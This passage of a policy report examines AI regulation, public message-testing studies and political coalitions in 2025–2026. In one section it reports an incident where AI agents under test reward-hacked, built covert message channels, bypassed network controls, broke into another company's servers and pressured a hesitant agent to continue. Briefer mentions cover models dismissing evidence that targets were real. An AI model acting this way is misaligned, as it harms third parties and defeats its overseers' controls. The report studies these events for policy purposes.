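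Four measures are a small sample, and other conditions changed between them. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned an expert report on frontier models, and SB 53 followed its recommendations, which gave him a reason to sign. Models had also become more capable. None of the four measures covered both discrimination and catastrophe, so they can't show how a combined bill would have fared. But leaving discrimination out was not enough to save SB 1047.

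The narrow scope clearly affected which laws survived. By mid-2026, California and New York both had catastrophe laws, while Colorado had removed its duty to prevent discrimination. Much of the difference is because the catastrophe laws imposed light duties and Colorado's imposed heavy ones, but the result still leaves people rejected by biased hiring tools without that protection.

### Three bills before Congress

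In June 2026 a discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, combined oversight of frontier models with many other subjects. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) mentions cybersecurity, education, jobs, fraud and the energy use of data centres. Seven weeks later, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the section on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Separating the section made it quicker to introduce, but the bill has not passed.

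*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals made by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

- **FRONTIER Act:** Trahan's revised version is the least prescriptive. It relies on independent organisations to verify safety and sets no binding federal standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it.
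- **MONITOR Act:** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would create a licensing system, in which a company needs approval before it releases an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI Act:** this discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before internal use. It would also let officials limit how fast capabilities grow, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

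Hashim and colleagues mention no provision on bias in any of the three. The SAFE AI Act's launch announcement, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), doesn't mention one either. In it, Jacobs says public safety, critical infrastructure and national security are at stake.

The SAFE AI Act's liability rule might indirectly cover some discrimination. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and an applicant whom Northfield's tool rejects is a third party. But a court would first have to treat a low ranking as an "action", and the rule would not cover an employer who intended the discrimination.

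Supporters of these bills no longer need a familiar harm to introduce extinction risk. In September, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) referred to an "existential threat to humankind" and called recent events "science fiction come to life". That month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute in a letter to Senate leaders about "plausibly existential risks to humanity". Several signatories work mainly on consumer protection or democracy. Their letter, which does not mention discrimination, asks for binding federal standards and independent audits of advanced models, and leaves further rules on children's chatbots for later.

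All three bills would leave stronger state laws in place, and Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". States could therefore still require companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as Colorado's first law would have done.

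## Tests of which messages persuade the public

Senator Schiff warned of an existential threat in September 2026 without first mentioning a familiar harm, but that doesn't show how voters react to such a warning. For most of the previous decade, people debating the continuum argument as a strategy relied on experience and guesswork. From late 2025, several organisations tested messages about AI on the public.

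A message can make people more worried about a danger, win their support for a policy, or get them to act, such as by signing a petition or writing to a politician. One often happens without the others. A parent may worry about chatbots but oppose a new regulator, and a voter who tells a pollster that AI needs strict laws may never mention it to a candidate. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on extinction headlines measured concern, which is the easiest of the three to change.

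### Extinction comes last in two rankings

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wanted to know which messages would make Americans act. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 people each answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and people picked the most and the least compelling. The technique is called maximum difference scaling, and a simple version of the score is

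score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

Each message appeared about 3,500 times. A message that people picked as most compelling 1,200 times and least compelling 500 times would score 0.2.

Messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about existential risk did worst, coming last or second to last in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth of the six themes. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which fits the appeal of warnings about AI misuse to people who care about security.

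This kind of test stops people from calling everything important, but one theme has to come last even if all six are persuasive. The ranking could be the same whether every message moved people to action or none did. Each theme also had only three messages, and a single one, about an AI therapist that made somebody doubt what was real, pulled down the average for mental health.

Survey respondents also didn't have to take any action. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The top-ranked theme might therefore produce less action than its score suggests.

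Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants the public to care more about AI. Their co-authors work for a campaign agency and a policy institute. They all believe the extinction risk is real, and admit that their conclusion will surprise readers in the AI safety community, who were moved by warnings of mortal danger.

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, used a stronger design. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk* (Nadel, 2025), its director had complained of a "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who join a campaign. The lab planned to assign people at random to eight conditions, so that the groups would differ only in what they read. In March 2026 it reported a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about a harm and then said how willing they were to act. On the lab's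 index of that willingness, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

The index is a better guide to the order of the harms than to the size of the gaps between them, and a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. More than a quarter of participants also signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that figure covers everyone in the trial, so it can't show which harm produced the signatures. Nadel had warned that messages that work in a controlled setting might fail outside it.

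The two studies had similar results for extinction but for little else. Jobs ranked first in the American study but well behind environmental harm in the British one, and Trippenbach and colleagues did not test an environmental message.

Neither ranking measures whether people who act on a familiar harm go on to demand protection from extinction. Suppose 1,000 people hear about chatbots and children, and 300 of them write to their representative asking for age checks. Another 1,000 hear about extinction, and 50 write asking for limits on training the most powerful models. The first message produces six times as many letters, but none of them asks for limits on training. Trippenbach and colleagues expect mobilisation over everyday concerns to create demand for broader safeguards too, but they did not test this step, which is the most important in their argument.

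### Three proposed psychological barriers

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public.

- **Mortality avoidance:** people defend themselves against reminders of their own death by dismissing them or holding on more tightly to what they already believe.
- **Exponential growth bias:** people underestimate anything that keeps doubling. An ability that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold in five years, so a realistic forecast of fast progress can feel absurd.
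- **Lack of self-reference:** people engage with and remember information better when they can relate it to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

All three explanations draw on established research in psychology, but the message test didn't measure any of them, so it doesn't show why messaging about extinction did badly.

The first explanation also fits the results poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction are reminders of death too, and they did better than messages about extinction. So did messages about children, and when the focus groups discussed children, people kept bringing up teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss a similar exception, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which raised public concern about nuclear war. They say this was because viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many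 remembered the bombing of European cities. That seems right, but it relies on the third barrier and suggests that people can face mass death when they have something real to picture.

The timing of Google searches is also what the third explanation would predict. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the 2023 letters and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of a teenager, Adam Raine, and the lawsuit that followed. The timing doesn't prove that the coverage caused the searches.

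### A script that follows the continuum

The closest thing to a test of the continuum argument itself is Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Engagious ran focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people listen to a script and continuously adjust a dial to show how they are reacting. The final version of the script had four parts:

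1. current problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy
2. emerging problems, illustrated by an AI model that escaped from a test
3. future problems: people who use AI to cause catastrophe or to control others, and AI that threatens humanity by itself
4. government measures, such as official testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for emergencies

The researchers had planned to start with worries people already had, "harness that credibility to introduce catastrophic risks", and then turn to regulation. Baum had recommended much the same in 2018.

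The script used in the first round, on 28 and 29 July 2026, tried to make catastrophe believable by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Engagious doesn't explain the difference. One plausible reason is that conservatives distrusted the messengers, as Vice President Vance did in September when he called the companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse".

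The failure matters because people in the first round had also heard about present harms before catastrophe. Among conservatives, the credibility gained from discussing present harms did not carry over to catastrophe. If the continuum argument persuades people simply by starting with a familiar subject, the first round should have been more persuasive.

Participants in that round nevertheless supported all six policies Engagious offered, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The six were testing by the US Department of Energy, compulsory incident reports, a kill switch, tighter export controls on chips, freedom for states to pass AI safety laws, and more say for citizens over data centres. Stix and Maas had hoped for this kind of agreement. It also suggests that the catastrophe part of the script is less necessary than Engagious assumed, at least for winning approval of a policy.

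### The Hugging Face incident

The second round replaced the three executives with the story of what OpenAI's models had done that month. OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July and published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August.

OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test how well several models could hack. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an AI agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, an internal server with a limited connection to the internet.

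The trouble had started during training in May. Agents that were supposed to work alone used Artifactory as a message board, leaving files there for other agents to read. They also found a way to make the server send requests to the internet for them. One team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the people who dealt with an Artifactory failure in early July did not know how significant it was. They rebuilt the server, which wiped the message board. By 8 July the agents had created another by writing messages in folder names.

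Over the next few days, the agents searched other companies' systems for the test's answers. They found login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, that people had accidentally exposed online. They used these and previously unknown security flaws to run their own commands on dozens of the company's servers, and obtained some private data. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and continued anyway. In a separate exchange, an agent stopped because it thought it shouldn't harm a real system, until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

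Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, the same day the agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

OpenAI attributes the behaviour largely to reward hacking, one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. That paper illustrated the problem in 2016 with a cleaning robot that blinds itself to the mess. The agents in the 2026 case broke into another company to cheat on a test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The cheating was also pointless. Most of the agents already had the hidden answer, and although they believed that the grader would check how they had found it, OpenAI's version did not.

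Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models dismissed evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

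These incidents support part of the argument for extinction risk. In OpenAI's case, agents got past controls without being told to, and some dropped their own tasks to collect access and credentials that might help the group. That resembles Häggström's premise that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to acquire resources. But the goal was a test score, people regained control within days, and OpenAI had lowered the safeguards itself. Khlaaf's reply that ordinary security engineering would have stopped the intrusion is also hard to dismiss, because somebody had noticed the problem in May. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", which is reasonable because it did limited damage and could have done much more.

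### What changed in the second round

Engagious reports that the new script had "a sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, they no longer regarded the future dangers as implausible fearmongering. Conservatives became grudgingly willing to accept regulation, though they still preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules or that officials would enforce them badly.

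The result fits the third proposed barrier, since the incident gave people something real to picture. But Engagious changed several things at once.

| | First round (28–29 July) | Second round (13 and 20 August) |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to take catastrophe seriously | warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei | the Hugging Face incident |
| Science fiction | not openly discussed | the script acknowledged the resemblance |
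| Effect of AI on people | it makes them "dumber" | it is "dehumanizing" |

Any of these changes could have helped. Participants in the second round mentioned *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and several episodes of *Star Trek*, and Engagious thinks the script's references to Hollywood may have prompted these mentions. If so, admitting that the danger sounds like a film may work better than avoiding the comparison, as researchers had done since 2015. A fairer test would have randomly assigned people in the same week to hear either the executives' warnings or the incident, with everything else unchanged.

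Focus groups can show how people reason and which phrases annoy them, but not what share of the country would react the same way. Engagious does not give the number of participants or name a sponsor. It also says that the opposing script it tested, with its promises of miracles in health and food production, was full of weak arguments. A stronger script might have focused on China, since some of the conservative men already feared that China would ignore any limits America accepted.

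The script may also describe the incident slightly unfairly. It said the model had engaged in deception, which isn't one of the four patterns of misaligned behaviour OpenAI lists, though the agents did forge administrator credentials. Round two ended six days before OpenAI published its full account. A campaign that depends on a real event is vulnerable if it gets the details wrong.

### Arguing for extinction directly

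Two other cases suggest that some audiences will accept the extinction argument without an introduction. The first is a talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026 by Nate Soares, president of MIRI, about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, answered objections from the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes, and then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares surveys from before and after the talk.

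Attendees estimated in two surveys how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

The medians make the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median answer (the 45th of 89) moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Kestin and Soares report the midpoints of those ranges, 50% and 70%. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. The effect depended on how much people already knew.

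| How much people had already heard | Number | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers' response is evidence against the idea that most people are psychologically unable to engage with extinction. But these newcomers had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction. Before the talk, 93% of the matched respondents already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a poll that year. The study had no comparison group, and the speaker co-wrote it. Kestin and Soares point out that people who have just heard a persuasive speaker may also feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous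 survey. The study did not measure whether the change lasted or whether anyone acted on it.

The second case is ControlAI, a campaign group that tells British politicians directly about the risk of extinction. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez, a member of its staff, describes 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 with parliamentarians and the rest with their staff. ControlAI asked the politicians to support a short public statement. Staffers and MPs who saw a draft warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians from different parties did. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives ControlAI's count as 125 signatories by 5 May 2026.

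This is good evidence against the staffers' prediction. The word alone does not put off every politician, and a campaign that followed the early advice would not have learned this. García Martínez recalls that the first ten supporters were the hardest to win, and that after 40 or 50, supporters began to recruit their colleagues.

But the signatures are weaker evidence of belief in extinction risk than they seem. The statement begins with the claim that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company heads "have stated" that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A politician can sign that as a true report of what other people think. In the second paragraph, the signatories praise specialised AI and say superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and in the third they ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. Someone worried only about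 security could support all of it.

The opening also appeals to what experts and executives say, a kind of argument that conservatives had rejected in the first Engagious round. Politicians may find it more persuasive because they have to rely on experts for most of what they vote on. A long private meeting also gives a campaigner time to answer objections, which a script or leaflet doesn't.

García Martínez credits part of the progress of ControlAI's campaign to sexualised deepfakes, which led some parliamentarians to ask whether existing laws were adequate. The campaign didn't base its pitch on the continuum argument, but it benefited from politicians who had started to make the connection themselves.

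By July 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) described Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the House of Lords, as leading the effort with ControlAI. The group has also advised on legislation. One 2026 amendment would let the government order British data centres to shut down in an AI emergency, and ControlAI says more than ten MPs support it. Members of the Lords and the devolved parliaments can't back a Commons amendment, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the number of signatories, but specific powers clearly attracted fewer names than a general statement.

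### Which present harm?

Brauner and Chan illustrated the continuum with a health algorithm that discriminated against Black patients. The message testers have mostly dropped that kind of example. Discrimination is not one of Trippenbach and colleagues' six themes, and Engagious did not list it among the current problems in its script. They chose harms that most people might expect to suffer themselves or fear for their children.

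FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three experiments with 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023, in which people read either a short message about AI and bias or no message. One metaphor the institute considered compares AI to an amplifier that turns up the volume of society's existing biases. All the messages were about bias, so the experiments can't show whether concern about bias leads to concern about catastrophe.

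FrameWorks' pilot survey of 250 people suggests a possible conflict between explaining bias and explaining extinction risk. Its two most effective definitions described AI as a process that finds patterns in data, and one added that AI lacks human-like awareness. Both made people less inclined to think of AI as conscious. They are a sensible way to explain bias because they direct attention to the data and the people who collected it. AI needn't be conscious to pose an extinction risk, but to understand that risk people have to imagine software that pursues goals and gets round obstacles. This may be harder for someone who has just learned to think of AI as a pattern-finder.

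The shared-opponent version of the continuum argument does better in surveys than its logic might suggest. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* put several statements about AI to American voters. One of the two with the highest net agreement was a warning that AI was helping "to install a rich and powerful elite". *What the UK public thinks about AI*, a report by the research group Diffusion on a survey of 2,774 British adults, found that the only message that appealed to supporters of both the Greens and the right-wing party Reform UK was a call to rein in the power of technology billionaires. Such messages could unite people who care about wages with people who fear superintelligence, but they might also make AI safety sound like a campaign against the rich and alienate anyone who dislikes such campaigns.

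The British survey also included dial tests of five policy messages. The most persuasive named who was responsible, described a concrete consequence and proposed a remedy. Hopeful messages without a named culprit or plan scored well while people listened, but badly once they had thought about them. Engagious' results call for similar caution, because the horror people feel on first hearing of the Hugging Face incident may also fade. In the British survey, people feared biological weapons and AI control of nuclear weapons but considered them unlikely, while they both feared and expected the loss of privacy.

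### Concern, support and action

Sources disagree about whether public concern is falling. One claim online is that the Seismic Foundation found concern about loss of control falling from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that concern is "holding steady" at around 60%, citing Seismic's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) and a British government survey from 2023. *On the Razor's Edge* is based on a survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe, which Trippenbach and colleagues date to June 2025. A single survey can't measure a change over two years, so the supposed fall must come from comparing it with an earlier poll. If that poll asked a different question, or asked people in different countries, the two percentages may not be comparable. The 60% figure comes from Seismic's own staff and is safer to use, though it also combines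 different polls.

Support for policies is easier to win than concern about catastrophe. Participants in Engagious' first round backed six measures, though many found the catastrophe argument unconvincing. Campaigners for a particular law may therefore need to persuade the public about extinction less than they think. This persuasion may matter more when the law is expensive or an opponent argues that it will eliminate jobs, because mild supporters could then abandon it.

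Action is the hardest response to get from the public and the least studied. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) counted signatures on real Change.org petitions in an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They focused on AI's economic effects and found little knowledge of them and widespread pessimism. Their main conclusion is that politicising AI reduces the potential for mobilisation. If this also applies to AI safety, a message that makes AI a partisan issue could draw more attention to it but make people less willing to sign petitions.

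A signature takes a few seconds, so it is a weak sign of commitment. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) included more demanding measures in experiments where people discussed a political issue with a chatbot. Participants could sign a real petition, give away some of their payment, or do a dull clicking task that earned a campaign organisation three pence per click, up to £3. Researchers could use the same measures to test the continuum argument by randomly assigning people to hear about present harms, extinction, or one followed by the other. Engagious tested the sequence without a randomly assigned comparison group. Social Change Lab randomly assigned people to hear about different harms, but tested each harm separately.

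In February 2026, around 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI and other technology companies. *One year of PauseAI UK* calls it the largest protest ever to focus exclusively on AI's risks, though 300 is a small crowd for a city of about nine million. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, organised the march with other groups, including Pull the Plug, which campaigns on AI's existing harms. The two groups turned out in equal numbers, and neither had to adopt the other's reasons for coming.

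## Coalitions of 2025 and 2026: state laws, superintelligence and the midterm elections

In 2025, when Congress considered stopping the states from regulating AI, American groups with different fears cooperated as the London marchers later did, but on a much larger scale.

### The ten-year bar on state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Overriding state laws with a national rule is called preemption. Congress had no AI law of its own to replace them. Senator Ted Cruz tied the Senate's version of the ban to federal money for broadband. On 1 July, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

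| Opponents | Examples | What they feared |
|---|---|---|
| Child-safety groups | Common Sense Media | states could not act on harmful chatbots or faked sexual images of children |
| Unions | AFL-CIO, Teamsters | no limits on surveillance at work or on driverless trucks |
| Artists | the actors' union SAG-AFTRA | losing protection against copies of their voices and faces |
| Civil-rights groups | Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights | losing laws against discriminatory algorithms |
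| Conservatives | Steve Bannon, Senator Josh Hawley, 17 Republican governors | technology companies and Washington gaining power over the states |
| AI safety groups | Americans for Responsible Innovation, Future of Life Institute | ten years in which nobody could set rules for advanced AI |

The bar on state AI laws threatened nearly every kind of AI law at once, so it united opponents with different concerns. Only the safety groups were thinking mainly about catastrophe. A musician in Nashville who wanted to keep Tennessee's law on cloned voices could oppose the bar without having an opinion about extinction or being persuaded that the two issues were connected.

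The 99 to 1 vote makes the opposition look stronger than it was. A few days earlier, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had agreed with Cruz on a five-year version of the bar. It exempted state laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics warned that this condition could cancel the exemption, and Blackburn withdrew her support. After the deal collapsed, even Cruz voted to remove the bar. The episode is better evidence that the coalition survived an attempt to win over two of its members with exemptions than that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI.

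### The December order and what came of it

In December 2025, President Trump tried to block state AI laws without Congress by ordering his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold money from them. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach*, wrote that the order "neutered" the states. That was premature, because a president can't repeal a state law. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month as Trump's order, although Transformer described her as trying to turn it into a copy of California's milder law.

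The order may have done more damage to laws on discrimination. It criticised Colorado's law by name, and in 2026 Colorado dropped the law's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, partly because of pressure from Washington. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws except those on child safety. Like the deal with Blackburn, that exemption gave one part of the coalition a reason to drop out.

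The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group objected for a different reason, complaining in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

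So the draft failed to split the coalition, perhaps because it offered the safety side too little. The issue was still open in December, when a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate debated it on a panel (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

### From Steve Bannon to Susan Rice

The Future of Life Institute tried to unite people behind its own demand. Its Statement on Superintelligence, published on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

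The signatories included Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, as well as Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 extinction statement, also signed, as did Prince Harry and an adviser to the Pope. The signatories spanned a far wider political range than those of either 2023 letter.

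A short preamble gives several reasons to sign. Superintelligence might make people economically obsolete, take away their freedom and dignity, threaten national security, or even cause extinction. The list only superficially resembles the continuum argument, because it includes no present harms such as refused loans or wrongful arrests. Every item is a possible effect of a system that nobody has built. Someone could sign because of whichever future harm seemed worst to them, without believing it was connected to present ones.

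Few of the signatories who made headlines came from the AI ethics community, and the statement's content gave that community little reason to sign. It is based on the assumption that companies might succeed in building superintelligence, which scholars such as Emily Bender and Alex Hanna consider hype, and it contains no demands about the AI that employers and police forces already use. Anyone who shares Émile Torres's view of AI safety would also object that the ban could be lifted once certain conditions were met, which concedes too much if superintelligence should never exist.

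The conditions helped keep the other signers together, since they are acceptable both to people who want superintelligence made safe and to people who expect the public never to agree to it. But the statement doesn't include a definition that a court could apply, an inspector, or a penalty, all of which a law would need. Bannon and Rice might well disagree about whether the inspector should answer to Washington or to an international agency.

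### Data centres

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, gave people something local to oppose. A photograph in *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) shows protesters at Utah's Capitol in May 2026 opposing a data centre planned for the state. Abigail Spanberger had already won the 2025 race for governor of Virginia after campaigning on high electricity bills and saying data centres should "pay their fair share", according to GZERO Media.

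In November 2026, 41 local measures on data centres were on the ballot, nearly 20 of them in Ohio. In *The AI Factions*, a guide to the groups that compete over AI policy, Gage (2026) counted 40 results against the industry, with Harwood, North Dakota, the only exception. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, while Perry, Ohio, set financial and operating conditions for companies that want tax breaks.

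Gage sees data centres as the issue on which left-wing critics of AI companies and Trump's populist supporters agree. People who fear extinction also have an interest in opposing them, because developers need enormous amounts of computing to train the most powerful models. But their interest only partly overlaps with the protesters'. Residents who object to a local data centre because of their electricity bills have no such reason to oppose one three states away, where the company could train the same model.

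The effect could still be large if enough places refuse data centres. Goldman Sachs warned investors after the election that short-term bans might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. If that happened, people worried about their bills would have done more to slow AI than the March 2023 pause letter did.

### AI Now turns to work and power

The AI Now Institute came to a similar view of what moves people. According to a paraphrase that AI Now reproduced, its co-executive director Amba Kak said the institute had focused on government policy but had learned that this would fail "unless power is built from below". She wanted people to see AI as something that affects their "material lives, not as this abstract tech thing over there". Her co-director, Sarah Myers West, said that putting AI everywhere was giving technology companies kinds of power that went well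 beyond profit.

After testing messages, Trippenbach and colleagues had given safety campaigners nearly the same advice, which was to talk about jobs and children. But they hoped that concern about jobs would lead to safeguards against extinction. AI Now's campaign is about jobs and power themselves, so the two groups could organise the same meeting in a warehouse but want different things from the people who came.

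Social Change Lab's June 2025 essay in Waging Nonviolence, *Where is the AI safety movement?*, argued that a movement had to explicitly connect wrongful arrests caused by biased algorithms with insiders' warnings about existential risk. It also said movements need, among other things, a shared grievance and a triggering event. By late 2026 Americans had plenty of both, but the main grievance on ballots was data centres, and few people who voted against one needed arguments about wrongful arrests or extinction to persuade them.

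### A resignation and a Senate bill

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that he worried about unsafe development and about people underestimating what AI could do. He accused AI labs of gambling with everyone's lives. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

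Critics of the 2023 letters suspected company heads of talking about extinction for profit. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon gave up his equity to leave, so the suspicion is hard to apply to him. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said.

Coxon gave his warning without first raising a familiar harm, and senators responded within days. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was working on a safety bill with Cruz and the Republican leader, John Thune. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that sources close to the talks said the resignation was a large part of the reason. This was quite a change for Cruz, who had championed the bar on state laws the year before and had called federal safety standards woke.

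The resignation was only part of the cause. AI agents had broken into other companies' systems that summer, so some of what Coxon warned about had already started to happen. LaCasse also mentions growing concern in Congress that developers were losing control of their models.

The senators' agreement was also weak. By 11 September they were disagreeing about how far the bill should go, and Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, predicted "a rocky road ahead". They had not passed the bill by early December.

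### What the June poll asked

Campaigners for federal rules could cite strong poll numbers. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is based on a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. The institute calls its research independent, but it has argued since 2023 for government action against extreme risks from AI, and it wrote the survey questions.

In most of the questions, people chose between two policies, each presented with an objection. In the main question, the choice was between compulsory safety and security measures for the most advanced models and no regulation, with users responsible for anything illegal. The measures included guardrails to stop anyone using AI to make biological weapons and to stop AI from evading human control. People preferred the compulsory measures by 78% to 8%.

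| Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|
| Compulsory standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| Compulsory standards or a temporary ban on more powerful AI | 66% to 21% |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% to 17% |
| Required or voluntary government review of the most capable models | 65% to 22% |
| Government-led or company-led safety standards | 62% to 24% |

Making people choose between policies is a better measure of support than asking whether they like safety. But the 78% comes from a comparison with no regulation at all, which few companies or politicians propose. The choice between government-led and company-led standards is closer to the real dispute, and support fell to 62% there.

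The most quoted results come from an easier format, in which people only agreed or disagreed. In that format, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure it is addressed. The second statement makes two claims, so someone who agreed with only one of them had no good answer. People also tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content.

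The institute gives a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. For a simple random sample of *n* people the margin is at most about

98 ÷ √*n* percentage points

which is 3.1 for 1,007 people. A margin of 4.2 is what a random sample of about 540 would give, so weighting the answers to match the population probably cost the survey nearly half its effective size. Neither figure covers the chance that people who join online survey panels think differently from everybody else. None of this threatens a result like 78% to 8%.

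One survey question was a small experiment in bundling AI rules. When people chose between banning a local data centre and allowing it with no AI-specific rules, 57% preferred the ban. When the data centre came with rules, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% preferred the data centre. The rules combined protection against extreme risks with transparency, security standards and help for workers, such as retraining. The package evidently increased support for the data centre, but the survey doesn't show whether people cared about biological weapons or about their jobs.

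### What candidates campaigned on

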